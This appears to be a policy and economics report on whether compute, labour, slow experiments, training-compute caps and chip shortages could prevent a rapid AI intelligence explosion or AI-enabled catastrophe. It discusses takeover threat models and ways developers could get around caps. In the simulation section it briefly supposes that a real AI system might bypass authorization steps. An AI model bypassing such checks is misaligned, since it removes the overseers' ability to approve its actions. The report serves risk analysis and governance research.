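If compute is fixed at 1 and labour starts at 1, output is 1. As labour grows, the term 0.5/L shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so even unlimited labour can at most double research output. With an elasticity of 2, there is no such limit.

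| Labour, with compute fixed at 1 | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550 |

Whether an explosion follows also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ F^λ, where *A* is now the quality of the algorithms. The exponent φ captures how existing progress affects further discoveries, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. An explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1 if labour and compute are substitutes, and φ alone to exceed 1 if they are complements. Values of 0.5 for φ and 0.7 for λ would therefore allow an explosion if labour and compute are substitutes, but not if they are complements. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because it would mean that a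 constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

The elasticity is therefore crucial, and nobody has a good estimate of it. The research group Epoch, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, bases its argument on the rest of the economy, where inputs are commonly complements to some degree. That is a reason to take the bottleneck seriously, but AI research may differ from the industries behind those estimates. An elasticity of 0.5 would also mean that, with labour fixed at 1, unlimited compute could no more than double output. Compute for AI experiments has grown by many orders of magnitude since the early 2010s, and it would be odd if most of that growth had been nearly useless.

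One answer is that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than a certain amount of compute. Each of these experiments takes more compute as the largest models grow, so a company can have far more compute than before and still be unable to run more of them.

Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily research compute and staff can substitute for each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose or fell relative to the price of compute. A stronger response means the two inputs are better substitutes. With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, it was −0.10. The model does not permit a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically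 indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

The two results support opposite conclusions, and the data cannot show which is right. The data consist of 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio had stayed constant. If the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

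Even if the second estimate is right, AI systems might ease the bottleneck. Researchers often test an idea on a small model and extrapolate to a large one. If AI systems learned to extrapolate from much smaller models than people can, a company could run more useful experiments on the same chips. It could also hold its best model's capability steady for a while and use better algorithms to run each full-sized experiment with less computing power.

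Human labour might be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out compute bottlenecks and models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In such a model, cheaper AI labour helps little if people still have to do an essential task, so AI systems must also become able to do more of the tasks.

### How strong the feedback is now

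Whitfill and Wu later joined seven other economists in a broader study, which describes their findings on substitution as inconclusive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or compute. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

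- how much research effort improves algorithms, allowing for ideas getting harder to find;
- how much more capable AI increases research effort;
- how much better algorithms increase AI capability.

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. A bottleneck in compute, data or human labour would lower one of these elasticities.

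Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that this gain has been rising.

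At 9 per cent, the loop has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If the elasticities stayed constant, it would eventually make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.6)) as they would from growth in human research and other outside inputs alone. At 90 per cent of the threshold, the multiple would be 10, the same speed-up that worries Ord, so self-improvement could become dangerous without becoming self-sustaining.

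The 9 per cent figure is very uncertain. In a July 2026 note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cunningham and Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Ord argues on mathematical grounds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion, because the outcome depends on returns at capability levels that nobody has reached yet.

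Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that stage's compute to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Further progress would then depend on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect them where results are easy to check. A spurt might also improve a model at optimising algorithms more than at other work.

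However, compute does not stay fixed for long. More capable AI earns more revenue, which developers can spend on more chips for experiments and training. A bottleneck that stops an explosion within a few months might constrain it much less over several years. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop. Its speed depends on how fast manufacturers can supply the chips.

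### Experiments at physical speed

AI researchers do most of their experiments on computers, but many feared catastrophes would also require a physical invention, such as a new pathogen or an advanced material, which can take weeks to test. Luuk lists a series of conditions that a fast catastrophe would require, one of which is that the agent learns quickly enough. Luuk also simulated how much intelligence would help.

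His simulated agents test hypotheses one at a time. There are 100 real hypotheses, and the harder scenarios add nine worthless ones for each real one. An agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, much as a chemist needs one result before planning the next experiment. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available; otherwise it picks at random. A test takes the same time whichever agent runs it.

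If *p* is the fraction of available hypotheses that would lead to progress, Luuk's formula for the speed-up from greater intelligence is

[β_high + (1 − β_high)p] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)p]

Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for a regular one. If half of the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast, since guessing works well enough. If one in a hundred is productive, it is 8.3 times as fast. As *p* approaches zero, the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

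This ceiling follows from the values Luuk chose for β, not from a discovery about superintelligence. Against a "naive" agent with a β of 0.009, the same formula allows a 100-fold speed-up, and the simulated advantage in the physical domain was about 55-fold. Nobody knows which value would describe a team of human scientists.

The claim that even a perfect agent must wait for some unavoidable tests is better supported. With β at 1, the agent needed 902 units of time in the physical domain and 9.4 in the digital one. Most of that gap also comes from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. The simulation shows how much slow tests would delay an agent, but not how slow real tests would be for a superintelligence. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster, which the simulation does not allow for.

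He also added authorization steps at ten points that lead to many further hypotheses. These steps made tests at those points take 20 times as long in the digital domain and 5 times as long in the physical domain.

| Domain | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorization | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
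| Physical, with authorization | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the digital domain, authorization slowed the superintelligent agent by a factor of almost 5 and the regular one by a factor of 1.6. Because the superintelligent agent had been wasting so little time, waiting for authorization made up most of its total. It still finished in about a third of the regular agent's time. It never tried to bypass an authorization step, though a real system might. All the agents achieved about the same results, so the simulation covers only delay.

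One objection to the idea that physical experiments would slow self-improvement is that a superintelligence could work out the answers from existing data. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. Another objection is that a superintelligence could run many experiments at once. Luuk replies that this does not shorten the longest experiment, and that some experiments cannot start until others have finished. He gives the example of medicine, where making a candidate drug takes days or weeks, testing its toxicity takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years.

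The example of medicine may lead us to overestimate how much protection the need for experiments gives. Clinical trials take years largely because doctors want to know that a drug is safe and that it works in most patients. Someone building a weapon does not need evidence of safety and may accept a high chance of failure. An attacker could therefore need far fewer and quicker tests than a legitimate inventor.

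### Novices in a laboratory

The physical world can also hold back people who have good instructions. Language models beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, but such tests do not show whether a beginner can use the advice in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The few earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

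The trial gave novices hands-on tasks in synthetic biology and compared those who could use language models with those who had to rely on the internet. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, so they could not choose a method to suit the results. Access to the models did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed the whole series of tasks, although the group with access did somewhat better on some individual steps.

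This is direct evidence that practical skill can be a bottleneck even when knowledge is plentiful. But few people in either group completed the series, so a trial of this size could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack and might gain more from an AI system's help with planning. It also did not test an AI system that operates laboratory robots, which would do the physical work in the novice's place.

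### Scenarios that need no slow experiment

Slow experiments most hinder the route that Luuk calls physical-domain innovation, such as a new superintelligence inventing an unprecedented weapon within days. A fast catastrophe of this kind is implausible unless the superintelligence could replace physical tests with accurate simulations.

The need for slow experiments does little to hinder his other two routes, which rely on something that already exists or on purely digital steps. For example, if published methods are enough to make a known pathogen, the attacker needs practical skill and equipment but no new science.

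An agent looking for a software flaw can often try an idea in seconds and run thousands of attempts in parallel. Some digital targets are slower to explore because they limit the number of attempts, or because defenders notice the failures and change the system. Unlike the time a cell culture needs, these protections depend on how people have built and guarded a particular system, and its owners can remove them.

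Experiments in AI research are digital, but training runs can last for months and use large amounts of scarce compute. Slow laboratory work would therefore not stop a software-only intelligence explosion, though a shortage of compute might. An AI system that became very capable this way would still need slow tests to develop a new physical weapon, but not to attack through existing networks. An attacker free to choose would have good reason to prefer the digital route, so laboratory delays are no reason to spend less on protecting computers.

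## Caps on training compute

A compute shortage can slow AI research unintentionally. Governments could also create one on purpose by capping the number of operations developers may use to train a model. If a dangerous system takes more compute to train than the cap allows, nobody can legally build it.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* favours limiting training compute over directly limiting what models can do, mainly because nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late to contain it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence.) A developer can calculate a training run's compute before starting it, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check the figure. More compute also tends to make a model more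 capable, although better data and methods can make up for having less of it.

Training is also easier to police than inference. According to *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. A government therefore could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch even small clusters of chips.

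### Duties and prohibitions

The compute thresholds that governments have adopted so far trigger duties instead of capping training, and a developer that fulfils those duties may train a model of any size. The first threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, as LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, likewise imposes transparency duties without limiting the size of training runs.

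Two proposals would forbid training above a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Aguirre's plan combines a cap on training with a speed limit on the finished system.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer reports to the government |
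| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer assesses and reduces risks and reports incidents |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Prohibited |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP of training | Prohibited |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP of training | Prohibited |
| Aguirre | 10²⁰ FLOP per second of inference | Prohibited |

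*Post-training* is the further training that turns a general model into, for example, a helpful assistant or a system that reasons step by step. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would limit it separately because people could keep using models trained before the treaty took effect, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Otherwise, developers could keep improving those models.

Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times as high as the one in the treaty. When he proposed it, it exceeded the compute used for any existing model, so developers could still have scaled up. The treaty's cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. A training run at the treaty's cap would cost about a million dollars. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and describes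 the limit as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough. It chose a low limit because setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

MIRI judged in November 2025 that the best models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Developers have released much stronger ones since. A treaty that exempts existing models therefore protects less the longer governments take to sign it.

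### How long a cap lasts

Suppose that a dangerous model would take *N* operations to train today, and that better methods divide this number by *g* every year. After *t* years the model takes N/gᵗ operations. A cap of *C* operations stops blocking it when N/gᵗ = C, which gives

t = ln(N/C) / ln(g)

The table shows the result in years for different gaps between the compute needed and the cap.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | 10-fold gap | 100-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap |
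|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The time a cap lasts depends on the logarithm of the permitted compute, so even a much lower cap adds only a few years. Replacing Aguirre's limit with the one in the treaty would cut the permitted compute by 99.9 per cent. That adds 6.3 years if *g* is 3, and 1.7 years if *g* is 60. Nobody knows *N*, but the logarithm also reduces the effect of errors in estimating it. If *g* is 3, an estimate that is ten times too high makes the cap fail 2.1 years earlier than expected.

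The formula assumes steady progress, but real progress comes partly in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size would immediately shrink a 1,000-fold gap to 139-fold. At a *g* of 3, the cap would last 4.5 years instead of 6.3, and governments relying on the average rate of progress would have little warning.

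Cheaper hardware also helps someone who trains a model in secret. The compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If *g* is 3, the cost of training a given model falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, and a project with a thousandth of the necessary budget could afford the model after about five years.

### Why estimates of progress differ

The most widely used value of *g* comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a formula that predicts a model's errors from its number of parameters *N* (a different *N* from the one above) and the amount of training data *D*. To represent better methods, they replaced these with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially over time:

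N_eff = N·exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·exp(b(Y − Y₀))

where *Y* is the year, *Y₀* is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are rates that they estimated from past models. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of exp(a + b) every year. They put this factor at about 3.

Other researchers have found much faster progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these estimates, including a second one by Ho and others (2025) and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). The highest is from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

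| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training before post-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly the same stage | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and others (2025), main method | Mostly the same stage | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
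| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

For each of several scores on an index of AI benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line shows how fast the compute needed was falling. The median slope implies that it fell by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, gives a factor of about 60. The range in the table is for his overall guess of 20.

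The individual results ran from about 2-fold a year at one score to about 30,000-fold at another, which led one critic to call the method unreliable. The critic also suspected that the high average came from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but kept others, including that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, Scher and the critic forecast similar falls for the following year, of very roughly 13-fold.

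Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient can be absurd when they are based on small samples. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Larger statistical models avoid such results but rely on stronger assumptions. For one of its models, Epoch AI assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated rate by a factor of up to nine.

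The estimated contribution of better methods also depends on the test chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that older methods can reach an easy target score with a little more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little. If the target is hard, older methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so nearly all the progress is attributed to better methods.

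More fundamentally, the estimates measure two kinds of progress. Some measure how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already demonstrated, which Scher calls *catch-up* progress. Others measure how quickly better methods improve the best models. Catching up can be faster because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well old methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave them.

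A cap can therefore last longer if governments impose it before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Anyone trying to defeat the cap would then have to discover the methods without a stronger model to copy, so the catch-up rates of 16 or 60 would overstate how fast it erodes. If a dangerous model already exists, those rates apply.

Past rates might also overstate the erosion because some methods save more compute the larger the model is. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared a modern transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would be more than 20,000-fold, and most of it would come from only two innovations. Some of the progress that seems to come from new discoveries may therefore come from a few old ones that save more compute as developers scale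 up, and a cap would stop those savings from growing.

This is encouraging for supporters of a cap, but the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, which a cap does not stop people from improving. It adds that models have become more capable over the past year without much growth in training compute.

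### Ways to do without the training

A developer who cannot train a larger model can use more compute at inference, letting a smaller model work longer on each answer. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord expected a rapid shift towards this to "derail" governance by training thresholds. The Centre for the Governance of AI's version of the paper, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, uses the milder phrase "potentially undermine". Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither the European nor the American legal threshold attached any obligation to inference, which leaves this route open.

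Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, measured how well inference can replace training. He compared models from the 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP ranges on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The smaller models had to generate about 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text, roughly the length of a short word) to answer 70 per cent correctly, while the larger ones needed 111,300. He concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute, although these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate of 10 to 100.

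Inference could not replace training indefinitely. In each period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Inference was also a worse substitute for training on some tasks than on others. He compared two models that OpenAI released together, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of using tools to serve customers.

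These results put a rough limit on how much a developer can weaken a cap by using more inference. Using inference to replace a factor of 10 in training compute reduces a 1,000-fold gap to 100-fold, which shortens the cap's life by 2.1 years if *g* is 3. Ansari suggests that extra inference might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rates, that would take roughly 200 to 600 times as much inference, if performance did not level off first. Few companies would pay for that much inference to answer ordinary questions, but a government or a criminal group might for one important task.

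Ruiloba Portilla's data come mostly from scientific and mathematical tests with easily checked answers, and many of the training figures are estimates. He also did not examine repeated sampling, in which a model produces many answers and a filter picks the best. The limit could therefore be looser than his results suggest.

Distillation saves more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the model it imitated, with 3 per cent of the training compute. This saving of more than 30-fold equals over three years of progress at a *g* of 3. The figure excludes the compute used to train the original. Because the original must be trained first, a cap that prevents a stronger model also prevents imitations of it. Under the treaty, developers could still distil the existing models that exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, which would spread today's capabilities to smaller models without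 creating greater capabilities.

A third route combines the two and may go beyond the capability of an existing model. Developers let a model work for a long time on hard problems, select its best answers and train a new model of similar size on them. The new model produces better answers, and they repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, improved in a similar way. Ruiloba Portilla could not tell whether companies are doing this with language models, but he found the conditions for it are in place. The cost of running one standard set of tests, for example, has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year. For a cap to restrict this route, officials would have to add up the training in all the rounds and decide whether producing the answers also counts as training.

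New methods could save compute in other ways. Individual improvements in post-training have usually raised performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. At a *g* of 3, one improvement of that size would shorten the time a cap remains effective by 1.5 to 3.1 years. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would fail if an approach other than deep learning succeeded, since that approach would probably need far less compute. Developers might also spread a training run across many clusters, each too small to attract attention.

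### What discoveries cost

A cap would last longer if it also slowed the search for better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines how much compute this search takes by cataloguing 36 innovations used in training the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated the total compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and the speed of the hardware.

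Many of the experiments were small. Those in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have allowed 25,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they were only faster ways to do the same calculation. Some of those still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for dividing a model among many chips, required machines about 600 times as fast as the one used for the transformer.

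About half of the innovations would still have been possible if governments had limited researchers to eight H100 chips or to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Barnett therefore doubts that caps alone would slow progress much. But losing the other half might matter a good deal. If all the innovations were equally valuable and nothing replaced the lost ones, a *g* of 3 would fall to its square root, about 1.7, and a 1,000-fold gap would last 12.6 years instead of 6.3.

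Both assumptions are doubtful. The transformer contributed far more than most of the other innovations, and even a very strict cap would have permitted it. Researchers with less compute would also try to use it more efficiently, for instance by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

The true requirements may also be higher than the catalogue suggests, because it leaves out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation depended on, and many of the later tests of whether the innovation worked in large models. It does not cover the private discoveries of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or improvements in post-training.

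The compute used to develop innovations has also risen, by a factor of about 2.5 a year among those that took a significant amount. If this continues, the median in 2028 will be 10²⁴ FLOP, equal to the treaty's limit. However, that median is the total for all the experiments behind an innovation, whereas the treaty limits each training run. A team could use 10²⁴ FLOP on a hundred runs of 10²² each without any run coming near the limit. To slow research directly, governments would have to limit a laboratory's total compute or its hardware.

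### Tightening the cap

Supporters of caps have three main answers to this erosion. Aguirre's is to limit inference as well. His maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is about the speed of 100,000 H100 chips, and a system running at that speed would take 116 days to reach the number of operations his training cap allows. Limiting how fast a system can think matters for a runaway that outpaces any human response, but it does not stop a slower system from working on one problem for months.

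Limits on inference would be harder to enforce than limits on training, because far more people run models than train them. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use. None was adequate against a powerful state that runs a model itself. Most of Ansari's evidence is about commercial providers, whose controls do not affect someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

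Governments could also lower the cap as methods improve. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty describes a technical body that would update the limits and whose head could change them for up to thirty days in an emergency. To keep pace with a *g* of 3, the 10²⁴ limit would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and 10²² after a little over four. If *g* were 10, it would have to fall to 10²² in two years.

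A cap at that level would be very hard to enforce. The treaty would require monitoring only for clusters larger than 16 H100 chips. By MIRI's figures, a cluster of that size would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice, but only about a week to reach 10²². A single H100 could reach 10²² in four months. Most home computers are 3 to 10 times slower than an H100, so the fastest of them could get there in about a year. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

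Pressure on a threshold can also lead regulators to raise it. The compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, so more and more models exceed any fixed threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that one group of experts has recommended raising the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. That may be sensible for a rule that identifies the most advanced models, but it would loosen a rule that has to keep a particular capability out of reach.

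The third answer is to restrict the research itself. Under the treaty, governments would prohibit or supervise work on distributed training, more efficient chips, and general methods that make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Developers could use only approved methods in monitored training runs, so an unknown method in a run would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues believe enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work. They dislike restricting research but see no alternative, since capability would otherwise keep rising through better methods.

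The formula supports their view of how much the restrictions could matter. If the restrictions reduced *g* from 3 to 1.5, a 1,000-fold gap would last 17 years instead of 6.3. Governments would have to lower the cap by a factor of about 130,000 to gain the same extra time.

Nobody has tried to restrict AI research on this scale, so there is no evidence that such a reduction is achievable. Researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and states may not open their classified programmes to rivals. Useful ideas can also fit into a short paper, which makes them harder to control than a large training run that needs a building full of chips. *The Closing Window* adds that if AI systems could do the research themselves, restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective. Governments would then have to control inference to prevent new discoveries, even if the systems doing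 the research were not otherwise dangerous.

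## Limited supplies of chips and electricity

A shortage of chips or electricity can restrict AI developers without a government having to set and enforce a cap on training compute, since nobody can train a model on chips they cannot buy or power. Bengio and colleagues list energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress or bring it to a plateau by 2030. Governments also create shortages on purpose. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in August 2026 the governor of Texas stopped large data centres from connecting to the state's main grid.

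### Slowing everyone or changing who leads

How much a shortage reduces a threat depends on which countries it affects. Suppose one country has 70 per cent of the world's AI chips and a rival has 30 per cent. The leader could block sales to the rival and buy the chips itself, making the split 90 to 10. Alternatively, a power shortage could leave each country able to run only half its chips. If better methods make compute three times as effective each year, as assumed earlier for caps, a country whose usable compute falls by a factor of *x* reaches a given dangerous capability ln(*x*)/ln(3) years later.

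| Situation | Leader's share | Rival's share | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70 | 30 | – | – | 9 months |
| Export ban | 90 | 10 | 3 months earlier | 12 months later | 24 months |
| Power shortage | 35 | 15 | 7.6 months later | 7.6 months later | 9 months |

The export ban helps if the threat is the rival building a dangerous system first, but if the threat is anyone building one, the ban brings it forward by three months. The power shortage delays the first dangerous system without changing who builds it. The example leaves out growth in chip supply, and a rival that copied the leader's methods would lose less time.

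The assumption that blocked chips go to other buyers is plausible. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, interim chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, told investors in November that new export rules would not affect revenue because so many other customers were waiting. She had an obvious reason to reassure investors, but the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules could cost Nvidia between 44 and 62 billion dollars in data-centre sales next year. If Kress is right, the rules change who gets the chips and leave the world total about the same.

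*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium and calls on every country to help keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. Denial should last longer against a terrorist group than against China, because a terrorist group cannot build its own chip industry. On competition between large states, the paper argues that a country with more chips could outcompete others economically, and it wants the United States to manufacture more of its own. Chip controls that serve this second purpose are meant to change which country leads, and they should not be expected to slow the leader.

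### American chips for China

The chip supply chain gives the United States unusual leverage. Nvidia designs its chips in America, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan on machines from a single Dutch supplier. American export law also covers chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government can restrict chips that never enter the country.

The controls date from October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says they have expanded progressively but "in fits and starts". In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

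It then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was roughly 18 months behind the company's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). A rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with a review of each case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

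- Exports must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must stay below half the number that American customers receive for use at home.
- Buyers must screen their own customers.
- A third party must test the chips in the United States.
- Chips that enter the United States on their way to China incur a 25 per cent tariff.

Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

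Officials can also loosen a case-by-case rule without changing its text. Three unnamed people told The Information, for its article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in approvals, since it now earns money from sales it used to forbid.

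Even so, few H200s reached Chinese data centres, because Beijing held them back. By May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) attributes this to guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted companies to use domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in American ones. Washington had to route the chips through American territory to collect the 25 per cent, which fed this fear. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, one import licence at a time (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

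Nvidia sold China 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, gave no reason. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The two figures cannot describe the same sales, because 2.4 billion dollars spread over 600,000 chips is 4,000 dollars each, far below what an H200 costs. Washington relaxed its constraint, but Beijing's own restriction took over much of its effect, so the events of 2026 are weak evidence of what would happen if China received H200s freely.

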